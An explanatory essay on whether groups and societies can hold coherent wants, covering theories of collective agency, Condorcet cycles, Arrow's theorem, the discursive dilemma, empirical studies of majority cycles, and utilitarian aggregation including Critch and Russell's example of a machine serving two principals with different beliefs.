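# Can a society have coherent values? Collective agents, the organism analogy and long-run futures

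## What it means to say that a society wants something

Collective agency is the capacity of a group to have goals and act on them as a single agent would. Philosophers, economists and political scientists study it because both ordinary speakers and social scientists describe firms, courts, churches and states as having wants and beliefs. Economists model a firm as one rational chooser, and scholars of international relations have modeled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War each in the same way. Ordinary speech makes it seem easier than it is to settle whether an entire society can want things in this sense and whether its wants can be coherent.

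The claim that a country wants lower emissions can mean that most citizens want them, which a pollster could check. It can also mean that the government has decided on them, in which case the evidence is a statute or a treaty. Or it can mean that the country behaves as if lower emissions were its aim, for example by closing coal plants, taxing fuel, and tightening the rules again after a bad year. One of these can easily be true without the others. A government can legislate a target that most voters dislike, and a country whose citizens mostly favour cuts can go on approving coal plants. Emissions can also fall for a decade because gas has become cheaper than coal, even if no citizen or minister was trying to reduce them.

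Christian List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, names some of these senses. An aggregate attitude summarises what the members think, using a rule such as majority. A corporate attitude is one that the group itself holds as an agent. A common attitude, which List places between these two, is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe the rest hold, and so on. The poll gives an aggregate attitude. The statute and the pattern of conduct are evidence of a corporate one, though a statute that nobody enforces is poor evidence.

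Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, finds much more ambiguity, counting at least ten meanings of the claim that a group believes something. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" is naturally read as a claim about most Russians. A historian who writes that Russia expected milder German demands at the Brest-Litovsk negotiations of 1917 means that a handful of diplomats did. Even when it is clear whose views are meant, a speaker may leave open how many of these people have to agree.

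### Agents and collective agents

An agent is something whose beliefs and goals explain its behaviour well. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions. An agent must represent how its surroundings are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on them in line with those beliefs and goals. In List's example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. The conditions are deliberately undemanding, so a cat meets them and a thermostat arguably does. They do not require consciousness, and List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that group agents have none, so one can say that a state wants something without supposing that it feels anything.

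A collective agent is a group that itself meets the conditions for agency, rather than one that merely contains agents, as every crowd does. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose joint work has shaped much of this debate, describe it as a collection of people organised so that the whole has beliefs and goals and acts on them through its members. Courts, firms and states are plausible candidates, unlike the people who happen to be in Times Square at noon. List also excludes strikers, who act together and may share an intention, because he thinks only the individual workers are agents. The members of a collective agent don't have to agree with each other. A state can still be an agent while its politicians fight for years over its direction, as long as an observer needs the state's goals to explain what it does overall.

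Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, spells out a stricter requirement in this tradition. A group under a dictator is not an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are simply the dictator's, and the same is true of a group that one subgroup strictly governs. By that standard, a country under an absolute ruler may behave as purposefully as any other without being an agent distinct from its ruler.

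Biologists use a related term, superorganism, for a group of organisms integrated enough to count as one organism. The usual example is an ant colony. Hyperorganism has no settled meaning, but it loosely refers to a very large group of organisms or entire societies that someone regards as one living agent.

### Unity, coherence and fidelity

People who say that a society wants something often conflate whether it acts as one, whether its goals are consistent, and whether those goals are its members' own. Unity is the degree to which the parts of a group pursue one set of goals rather than rival ones. Coherence is consistency among the group's goals or judgments, at one time and over time. Fidelity is the degree to which the group's goals reflect those of its members, who may be individuals or smaller groups.

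Unity, coherence and fidelity can each occur without the others. A conscript army can have only unity. Every unit obeys the general, but he orders the army both to preserve a bridge for its own supplies and to blow it up by Friday, and the conscripts, who want to go home, care about neither. A political party can have only coherence, if a hired editor has removed the contradictions from its programme but its factions sabotage one another and its members never wanted most of what the programme contains. An opinion poll can have only fidelity. A pollster may accurately record that most voters want lower taxes, most want more public services and most want no new debt, while nobody is working to achieve all three together. The voters need not be confused, because majorities of consistent people can endorse an inconsistent set of positions, a result that theorists call the discursive dilemma.

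A market can be coherent without being a collective agent. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, which List describes, traders could buy a bet that paid one dollar if the Democratic candidate won. A trader who thinks this 60 per cent likely, and who is indifferent to risk, will pay up to 60 cents, so the price can represent the market's degree of belief. If this bet costs 60 cents and the opposite bet costs only 30, anyone can buy both for 90 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. People who do so push the prices up until the opportunity disappears. The market's probabilities become consistent even though no trader is aiming for consistency. A society's goals might similarly come to fit together through pressure on its members, without anyone considering all the goals together.

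Low fidelity is easy to miss because people infer one another's wishes from conduct. List cites a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American adults grossly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. A practice can continue after people stop supporting it, because each participant thinks the others approve. An observer who inferred the members' wishes from what the society does would make the same mistake as the members.

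Unity also differs from cohesion, which consists of the ties of help among members. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) represents these ties as a network of subgroups, with an arrow from each helper to those it helps, and requires the network to include every member. One party successfully helps another achieve a result when the other tries to achieve it and the helper ensures that the attempt succeeds. Three people lifting a piano can form such a network, each helping the other two, and so can a gang of robbers. Cohesion makes joint action possible but does not guarantee that the group's goals are consistent.

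### Group wants as a sum of members' wants

The simplest theory is that a group wants what its members want. Anthony Quinton held in 1975 that to say the working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is just to say that all or most workers are. Philosophers call this the summative view. It suits a country of sixty million people, most of whom have never met, and it means that a group cannot want what most of its members reject. But it needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns members' preferences or judgments into those of the group, and simple majority is only one such rule. The political scientist William Riker argued on this ground that there is no will of the people apart from the voting procedure.

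The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* sets out Margaret Gilbert's counterexamples to the view that a group's belief is simply a belief its members share. In one, every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral, but each keeps quiet for fear of what colleagues and students would say. Few people would attribute the opinion to the department. Requiring that the members also know they agree does not solve the problem. In another example, a company's dress-code committee and telephone committee have the same members, who all think spandex unsuitable for the office and know that they all think so. The dress-code committee plausibly has a view about spandex, but the telephone committee does not. So an openly shared opinion does not seem to be enough for a group belief. It does not seem necessary either, since politicians under pressure from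 constituents can vote for a ban that none of them personally favours, and observers will attribute the position to them as a group.

These cases are persuasive for bodies that have a task and a way of speaking officially, but much less so for a population. Pettigrew thinks most of the rival accounts capture, or nearly capture, one thing people mean when they attribute an attitude to a group, and that the arguments meant to rule out competing accounts fail. To find out whether Russia thought Rasputin was evil, in the usual sense of that claim, one has to count the Russians who thought so.

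A group's agreement on a conclusion may hide incoherence in its members' reasons. Pettigrew imagines a field in which every scientist accepts the same theory. Half of them think it is the simpler theory and value simplicity most; the others think it is less simple but a better explanation, and value explanation most. The epistemologist Jennifer Lackey holds that a group has a belief only if its members' grounds for it don't contradict one another, so on her account the field does not believe the theory. Pettigrew holds that it does, because the belief explains what the field funds and teaches. Majority support for lower emissions could be similar, with some citizens worried about the climate and others only about dependence on imported oil. The majority would be real, but it might disappear if a large domestic oilfield were discovered.

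### Joint commitment and group structure

Non-summative theorists hold that a group's attitude depends on something besides a count of its members' attitudes. For Gilbert, it also depends on what the members have undertaken to one another. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, proposed a "joint acceptance" model of group belief and noted an analogous phenomenon for group preference. She later developed the idea into an account of plural subjects, in which each person lets the others know that they are ready to pursue a goal together as a body if the rest are too. Once everyone has done so, and everyone knows it, they are jointly committed and form the plural subject of that goal.

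On Gilbert's account, a joint commitment changes what members owe each other. If two people are out walking together and one veers off without a word, the other has a right to object, and neither can cancel the arrangement alone. Members don't have to agree privately with the group's view. A committee member may think it mistaken, as long as she doesn't flatly contradict it when speaking as a member, and she can always give her own view by starting with "personally". Gilbert also allows that a commitment made under coercion still binds. A plural subject can therefore have a goal that some of its members never wanted, so her account doesn't guarantee that a group's goals reflect those of its members.

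Deborah Tollefsen has objected that Gilbert's account is circular, because people must already understand what it is to be one body before they can commit to acting as one. Gilbert answers that "plural subject" is a technical term, which she defines in terms of joint commitment. The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela raised the objection that matters here, which concerns scale. Nobody supposes that each worker on an IBM assembly line has expressed a readiness to believe, with all the others, that profits are down. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Gilbert can say that the board of directors is the plural subject and that a convention makes its beliefs count as the company's. If we treat a country the same way, "the country wants lower emissions" is again a claim about what the government has decided, and citizens are involved only through whatever convention lets the government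 speak for them.

List and Pettit do not require a commitment among all the members. On their functional account, a group has beliefs and goals if its organisation plays the role that beliefs and goals play in any other agent. Moen lists their three standards of rationality: someone must be able to act on the group's behalf, the group's attitudes must be consistent with one another, and the group must ensure, as far as it can, that its beliefs are true. Majority voting cannot guarantee consistency, so a group that reliably meets the second standard will sometimes have to adopt a judgment that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the judgment as the group's own.

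An official position is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. Pettigrew points out that a body may have rules that determine what it "believes" on some question but have no desires and no power to act. A national climate target would be such a position if no ministry had the means to pursue it.

### Whether talk of group goals is only shorthand

Many people's first reaction is that only individuals want things. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts two versions of this scepticism. Shortly after the Second World War, when commentators were debating the guilt of the German people, Lewis argued that only individuals act and can be held accountable, so a statement about what a group did is at best shorthand for what its members did. Velasquez later accepted that we can describe a corporation as if it had intentions, but held that only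 conscious minds literally have them.

The usual reply is that shorthand which predicts behaviour needs explaining. List's argument for this has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of what certain organised groups do without ascribing goals to them. The second is that if explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, that is a provisional reason to think it has the property. Physicists accept electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. The argument applies only to groups for which the first premise is true, so it doesn't apply to pedestrians on a street, and it has to be made separately for each society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that false theories sometimes predict well too. The reply seems sufficient against Velasquez, because one can agree that a state has no conscious mind and still need to ascribe goals to it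 to explain its conduct.

Moen disputes the first premise. Suppose a cabinet votes separately on whether warming is a serious threat and whether a carbon tax would reduce it, and adopts the tax if both motions pass. A minister who accepts the threat but thinks the tax useless has a reason to vote that there is no serious threat. If her vote is decisive, the cabinet officially denies something that most of its ministers believe, because one minister wanted to block the tax. Anyone who treated the cabinet as a rational agent responding to evidence would have predicted the opposite. Moen concludes that treating groups as agents reliably predicts what they do only in ideal circumstances.

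This is a serious limit on the realist case, particularly for legislatures and cabinets, where members have strong interests and know the rules well. It does not restore Lewis's shorthand, because the cabinet's verdict on warming reflects only the opinion of the ministers who really doubted the threat, and explaining it requires knowing the voting procedure as well as the members' aims. Moen's argument does not settle how often strategic behaviour of this kind defeats prediction at the level of the group. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a three-person committee and a state that has pursued the same border claim through ten governments.

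Pettigrew concludes that people should stop ascribing beliefs to groups, because hearers so often cannot tell which meaning the speaker intends. This conclusion does not depend on who is right about agency. List asks only that speakers say which kind of attitude they mean, and this milder advice seems adequate for wants. "Most citizens favour lower emissions, and parliament has not legislated for them" is slightly longer than "the country wants lower emissions", but it makes clear where the disagreement is.

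## Combining members' preferences and judgments

If a group's wants are a sum of its members' wants, someone has to choose an aggregation rule, and the obvious candidate is majority vote. But majority vote can produce inconsistent results even when every member is consistent. Suppose three councillors can fund only one project, either an arena (A), a bridge (B) or a clinic (C), and they rank the projects as follows.

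| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | arena | bridge | clinic |
| Omar | bridge | clinic | arena |
| Ruth | clinic | arena | bridge |

Lena and Ruth prefer the arena to the bridge, and Lena and Omar prefer the bridge to the clinic. A consistent person with both preferences would also prefer the arena to the clinic, but Omar and Ruth prefer the clinic to the arena. Whichever project the council picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and theorists call it a Condorcet cycle. The council has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes.

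A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. Suppose the chair puts two projects to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If the first vote is between the arena and the bridge, the arena wins and then loses to the clinic. If it is between the bridge and the clinic, the bridge wins and then loses to the arena. If it is between the clinic and the arena, the clinic wins and then loses to the bridge. The chair can get any result she likes by holding her favourite back until the last vote, even though a majority decides each vote.

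The councillors can resist if they see what the chair is doing. When the chair leaves the clinic for the final round, Lena, who likes it least, can vote for the bridge in the opening round even though she prefers the arena. The bridge then beats the clinic, and she gets her second choice instead of her third. But anyone who infers her preferences from her votes will get them wrong.

With a fourth option, the chair can get a result that all the councillors consider worse than the same alternative. Suppose the fourth option is a dispensary (D), which each of them ranks immediately below the clinic. The bridge beats the clinic, the arena beats the bridge, and then Omar and Ruth vote for the dispensary over the arena. The council ends up with the dispensary, although all three members prefer the clinic. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) cites a 1979 result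 by the political scientist Richard McKelvey, which implies that when options differ in several respects, a cycle among three of them can extend to the entire set.

### Arrow's theorem

One might hope to avoid cycles by choosing a better rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings has all the properties one would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in what is now their standard form:

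- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of consistent rankings that the members might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
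- Nondictatorship: there is no member whose preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.

If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting on pairs of options meets every condition except social ordering.

One proof of the theorem uses Condorcet's pattern. Call a set of members decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Take any decisive set with at least two members and split it into North and South. Suppose that North ranks the options A, B, C, that South ranks them B, C, A, and that everyone else ranks them C, A, B. North and South both prefer B to C, so the group must too.

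If the group ranks A above C, it sides with North against everyone else. If not, it ranks C at least level with A. Since it ranks B above C, it must then rank B above A, siding with South against everyone else. Either way, one part of the decisive set prevails alone on one pair of options, and by independence it will do so whenever members divide over that pair in the same way.

North's power then extends to other pairs of options. Suppose North prevails alone in putting A above C. Suppose also that every member ranks X above A and C above Y, but only North ranks A above C. The group must put X above A, A above C and C above Y, and therefore X above Y. This holds however the members outside North rank X and Y, so North is decisive on that pair too, and similar arguments cover the remaining pairs. The same splitting argument then applies to North, and to part of North, until the decisive set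 has one member, who is a dictator.

Rules that avoid both cycles and dictators usually give up independence. In the Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Barbaro and Kurella imagine an electorate in which 60 per cent rank the options A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. For every hundred voters, B gets 140 points and A gets 120, so B wins although most voters prefer A. If the 40 per cent moved C to the bottom of their ranking, A would win by 160 to 140, although nobody would have changed their mind about A and B. A defender of the Borda count can reply that the position of C is evidence of how strongly the minority prefers B to A.

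Arrow thought that nobody could meaningfully compare the strength of different people's preferences, so he considered only rules that use rankings. His theorem therefore doesn't cover theories that use strength of preference, such as John Harsanyi's account of a group's goal as a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to society a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later defended the standard on practical grounds. If a group's preferences form a ranking, its final choice, unlike the councillors', doesn't depend on the path it took. Relaxing the standard slightly doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, every rule that meets the other conditions creates an oligarchy. The group prefers whatever all the oligarchs prefer,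 and each oligarch can veto any preference. Buchanan may be right that a society has no duty to be consistent, but anyone who claims that a society has coherent values has already accepted that standard for it.

### How often majorities cycle

Arrow's theorem shows that combining preferences can produce incoherent results, but not how often it does. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and *The Australian Vote* (2025) counts 12 that produce a cycle, or one in 18. Real voters do not pick rankings at random, and for a long time researchers had too few suitable records to say how much this affects the frequency of cycles. Van Deemen reviewed the known cases in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014) and considered the matter unsettled.

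Much more evidence is now available. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries from 1996 to 2021. The 424,413 respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) used actual ranked ballots from three countries and polls from a free online voting service.

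| Study | Sample | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Barbaro and Kurella | 212 parliamentary elections (surveys) | 0 |
| Barbaro and Kurella | 41 presidential elections (surveys) | 1 (2.4%) |
| Todd and Volić | 538 United States elections (ballots) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Todd and Volić | 1,070 Scottish council elections (ballots) | 14 (1.3%) |
| Todd and Volić | 328 Australian elections (ballots) | 0 |
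| Todd and Volić | 22,309 online polls | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The one presidential case, in Peru in 2011, disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella reweighted the sample to correct for groups of voters it under-represented. They also looked for cycles among options that all lose to the winner. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five had a cycle.

Both American cycles were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In either race, fewer than 25 voters could have created a Condorcet winner by reversing one preference each.

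The online polls have a much higher rate, but some of them probably ended in ties, since the polls that did have a winner averaged only 33 ballots for nine options. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a varied collection of rankings, including votes, Tour de France races and comparisons of cities. In 86 per cent of cases one option beats all the others, and in a further 8 per cent some option loses to none. The remaining 6 per cent must contain a cycle. Among the city rankings, 35 per cent do. So cycles are rare in elections for public office but fairly common in some other collections of rankings.

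Much of the difference may come from the way voters think about parties. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting avoids cycles if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed in a line, say from left to right, so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that there is then always a Condorcet winner if the number of voters is odd. This winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on the left as on the right. Any option further left loses to it because the median voter and everyone to the right prefer the median voter's favourite, and the same holds in reverse for options further right.

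The councillors' preferences are not single-peaked in any order of the three projects. A single-peaked voter never ranks the middle project last, but each project is some councillor's last choice, so none of them can be in the middle. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2014) makes this point about Condorcet's example.

In a large electorate, some people's preferences will always fail to fit the line. Barbaro and Kurella found that this matters little if enough voters roughly fit it. Among the 938 respondents in their Dutch survey for 2017, the conservative VVD led the left-wing GroenLinks by 8, and the centrist D66 led the VVD by 15. These margins are small, but reversing both, and so creating a cycle, would take many more people who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 respondents gave that ranking, because few people put the centrist party below both of its rivals.

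Majorities can be less consistent about policy than they are in these elections. Suppose that three selfish people divide a pie by majority vote. Equal thirds lose to a proposal that gives half each to Lena and Omar. That proposal loses to one that gives Omar three quarters and Ruth one quarter. Lena and Ruth then vote to go back to equal thirds. The votes form a cycle even though each person simply wants a larger slice. A budget or a tax code is at least partly a division of this kind.

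Majorities can also have a consistent preference that their institutions don't follow. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61 per cent of parliamentary elections under proportional representation. Vicente Fox won Mexico's presidency in 2000 although, according to survey evidence, he would have lost to each of the other candidates head-to-head. In national elections, failure to follow the majority's preference seems a more common problem than incoherence in that preference.

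### The discursive dilemma

Besides ranking options, members make judgments about facts and reasons, and majority judgments can be inconsistent too. Suppose the residents of a coastal town all agree that it should build a sea wall if and only if flooding is likely, a wall would stop it, and the town can afford one. One fifth of the residents reject only the first condition, another fifth only the second, and another fifth only the third, while the rest accept all three. Each condition then has the support of four fifths of the residents, but three fifths oppose building the wall.

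| Share of residents | Flooding is likely | A wall would stop it | The town can afford it | Build the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | yes | yes | no |
| 20% | yes | no | yes | no |
| 20% | yes | yes | no | no |
| 40% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Result | yes (80%) | yes (80%) | yes (80%) | no (60%) |

Each resident is consistent, but the town is not, because it accepts every condition and rejects what follows from them. Large majorities do not prevent this, because a different fifth of the residents rejects each condition. In general, if a share p of the members accepts each of k premises, the share that accepts them all can be as low as 1 − k(1 − p). With three premises at 80 per cent, this minimum is 40 per cent, and with five it is zero. Each of the five promises in a manifesto could therefore have the support of 80 per cent of voters even if no voter supports all five.

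Legal scholars identified the problem in courts. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a breach-of-contract case with three judges. One thinks there was no valid contract, another thinks there was one but that nobody breached it, and only the third finds the defendant liable. Two judges accept that there was a contract, and two accept that the defendant's conduct was a breach, so the defendant loses if the court votes on each issue but wins if it votes on liability. List and Pettit also imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One doubts that the danger is serious, another that the device works, and the third that they can bear the loss. All three oppose the sacrifice, although a majority accepts each reason for it.

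### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem also affects rules other than majority voting. They assume that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. This means that for every proposition on the agenda, the member accepts either it or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from what she already accepts. They require the same of the group's judgments and place three conditions on the rule that produces them. Universal domain requires the rule to work for every combination of such members. Anonymity requires the rule to give the same result if members swap opinions, so nobody's view has special weight. Systematicity requires the rule to treat all propositions alike, so if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or rejects both. No rule can meet all these requirements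 if the agenda contains two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation.

To prove the result for three members, suppose one accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but it has not accepted P. The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding pairs of members, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, which keeps the three counts equal. In even-numbered groups, the members can split equally between "P and Q" and its negation, so the group must accept both or neither.

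In a 2004 companion paper with the same main title, List and Pettit recall a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority voting is the only rule that meets a short list of attractive conditions, including equal weight for every vote. Majority rule has problems only when a group has to decide more than a single yes-or-no question and its answers must be consistent.

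Systematicity is the most questionable of the three conditions, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. It requires the town to treat a question about the likelihood of floods the same way as the question of whether to build, though many people would think it sensible to treat them differently.

### Ways out and what they cost

A group can avoid the dilemma if its members' opinions happen to align. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves a counterpart to Black's result. Suppose the members can be arranged in a single line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is in the majority on every proposition, so the group's judgments match hers and are consistent because hers are. The town's residents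 cannot be arranged this way, because each of the dissenting fifths would have to be at one end, and a line has only two ends. A society that relies on alignment is coherent only while its members' opinions keep this pattern. Discussion might bring opinions closer to it, but List and Pettit are cautious about relying on that and cite Cass Sunstein's work on how discussion can polarise groups.

The town can instead vote on the three conditions and use the results to decide whether to build. This premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, since residents never vote directly on the wall. It produces consistent judgments, but the town builds a wall that 60 per cent of its residents oppose, and the workers in List and Pettit's example would make a sacrifice that all of them oppose. The members must also agree on which questions are the premises. Someone who is certain that the town should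 not build may start from that and conclude that one of the conditions must be false. The town could also vote only on the wall, but it would then have no agreed reasons for its decision.

Groups that make decisions over months or years often give priority to whatever they decided first. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Suppose the budget allows either the tax cut or the defence increase, but not both without spending cuts elsewhere. A third of the members want all three measures, another third want only the tax cut, and the rest want only the defence increase. This gives two-thirds majorities for the tax cut, for the defence increase and against the spending cuts. If the party decides on the spending cuts last, it has to make them. If it decides on defence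 last, it has to give up the defence increase, and if it decides on taxes last, it has to give up the tax cut. Each resulting programme is consistent, but two thirds of the party disagree with the decision made last. Whoever controls the timetable has the same power as the chair of the council.

Requiring more than a bare majority has a different drawback, because it can leave questions undecided. A group answering k questions will never accept contradictory propositions if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Fewer than one in k members then reject any accepted proposition, so at least one member, who is consistent, accepts all of them. The town has four questions, so each proposition needs more than 75 per cent support. All three conditions pass with 80 per cent, but neither side has enough votes to decide whether to build. If officials infer from the conditions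 that the town should build the wall, they will build it against the wishes of 60 per cent of residents. Otherwise, the town has accepted every reason for a wall without deciding whether to build one. A unanimity requirement would avoid this problem, because none of the conditions would pass, but a large group that needed unanimity could hardly ever act.

A group can easily be coherent if one person decides everything. List and Pettit call this the authority strategy, and it gives up anonymity. They think groups are more likely to adopt a limited version, in which directors or a small committee intervene only when the members' votes conflict, and members can appeal. Moen describes a standard under which a group that follows a dictator is not a separate agent. By that standard, the more a group relies on its committee, the weaker its claim to have goals of its own.

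Finally, a group can tolerate the contradiction, or accept the premises and not draw the conclusion. List and Pettit set both options aside because such judgments could hardly guide action. For example, the town could not act on a contradictory judgment that it should both build the wall and not build it.

### Coherence against the majority

List and Pettit conclude that groups can become rational only by being less responsive to their members. To stay coherent, a group that gives everyone an equal say, accepts any combination of opinions and has to answer connected questions must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Such a group can still be partly faithful to its members' opinions. The town with the wall follows its residents' opinions about floods, engineering and money, but overrides their opinion about building.

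One objection is that groups rarely need an official view on every premise. A parliament can pass a law whose supporters have different reasons for it, and a vote on the law alone cannot be inconsistent. This works well for isolated decisions. List and Pettit anticipated the objection and argued that courts, committees and parties often have to justify what they do, and that the past decisions of any group with lasting purposes bear on its later ones. For example, if a state has signed a climate treaty, a decision to build a new coal plant may conflict with that commitment.

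The strategic voting that Moen describes in cabinets is a more damaging problem. If the 60 per cent who oppose the wall all vote that the town can't afford it, the wall is not built, and the town's official position is that it can't afford one, although 80 per cent of residents believe it can. The premise-based procedure therefore fully protects coherence only where members care more about getting each question right than about the outcome.

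A departure from majority opinion also may not reveal much about agency. List and Pettit treat it as a reason to regard the judgment as the group's own. But a clerk could apply the premise-based procedure to postal ballots from strangers and get a consistent set of judgments that most of them reject, and nobody would say that the strangers had become an agent. Agency seems to depend more on whether anyone in the group notices contradictions, corrects them and acts on the result.

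Others have questioned whether a society should want coherent majorities. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, whom Barbaro and Kurella mention, argued in 1983 that cycles can protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority. If the same coalition wins every vote, its preferences may be consistent, but everyone else has little reason to accept the results. When majorities cycle, people who lose one vote can find allies for a different proposal later.

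## Bargaining among members who want different things

A majority can overrule a minority, but many groups need everyone's consent. Partners in a firm, parties in a coalition government and states negotiating a treaty can each refuse to agree, so they have to bargain. What a member will accept depends on how strongly it prefers one outcome to another, which the rankings in Arrow's theorem leave out.

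### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists describe strength of preference with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a group of such agents also maximises expected utility, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) proves that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

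For example, suppose two villages, Upham and Lowick, have a joint grant that will pay for one project.

| Project | Utility for Upham | Utility for Lowick |
|---|---|---|
| School in Upham | 10 | 0 |
| School in Lowick | 0 | 10 |
| Shared bus service | 4 | 4 |
| No project | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a lottery gives a 40 per cent chance of a school in Upham, a 40 per cent chance of one in Lowick and a 20 per cent chance of no project. On average it is worth 4 to each village, so both are indifferent between the lottery and the bus, and the group must be too. If the group counts "no project" as zero, it must value the bus at 40 per cent of its value for Upham's school plus 40 per cent of its value for Lowick's. Similar comparisons fix its value for any other project. The group therefore only has to decide how much it values each school, and those two values determine the villages' weights.

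With equal weights of 1, each school scores 10 and the bus scores 8. If Upham's weight is 2 and Lowick's is still 1, Upham's school scores 20, Lowick's scores 10 and the bus scores 12. No pair of positive weights puts the bus first, although it looks like the natural compromise. Both villages would rather toss a coin for the school than share the bus, because the toss is worth 5 to each of them on average and the bus is worth 4.

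The theorem does not specify the weights, and they are hard to choose because utility has no natural unit. If Lowick multiplied all its numbers by three, they would describe the same preferences, but Lowick's school would have the highest total unless the group reduced Lowick's weight.

### When members disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example of a problem that arises when people disagree about them. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. Each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer the duel. But one will win and the other will die, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4. A group that weighted the two men equally would therefore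 call off the duel, even though both want to fight.

Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity. The men agree only because their conflicting values and conflicting beliefs cancel out, so he thinks the group has no good reason to act on their agreement. Mongin and others had earlier proved that when members differ in both values and beliefs, a group generally cannot maximise expected utility while respecting every unanimous preference unless it has a dictator.

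Gilboa and colleagues respond by weakening the unanimity condition. The group has to follow its members only when they are comparing options whose probabilities they all agree on. This is enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities. The difficulty remains when members are allowed to be undecided between several probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the unanimity condition can conflict with respect for members' tastes even if they all consider the same set of probabilities.

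Members who are free to leave may not accept a group that overrides them in this way. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. If either nation finds the joint system unattractive, judging by its own beliefs, they may build rival systems instead.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out what such members would agree to. In their example, a machine will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob, who is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Whatever the colour, each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the machine always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

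No fixed weights produce this policy. A machine that maximises a weighted sum gives Alice the whole cake if she has more than two thirds of the weight, gives it to Bob if he does, and otherwise halves it, whatever the cake's colour. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one where no change would benefit one member without harming another, must multiply each member's weight by the probability that member gave to whatever the machine observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake.

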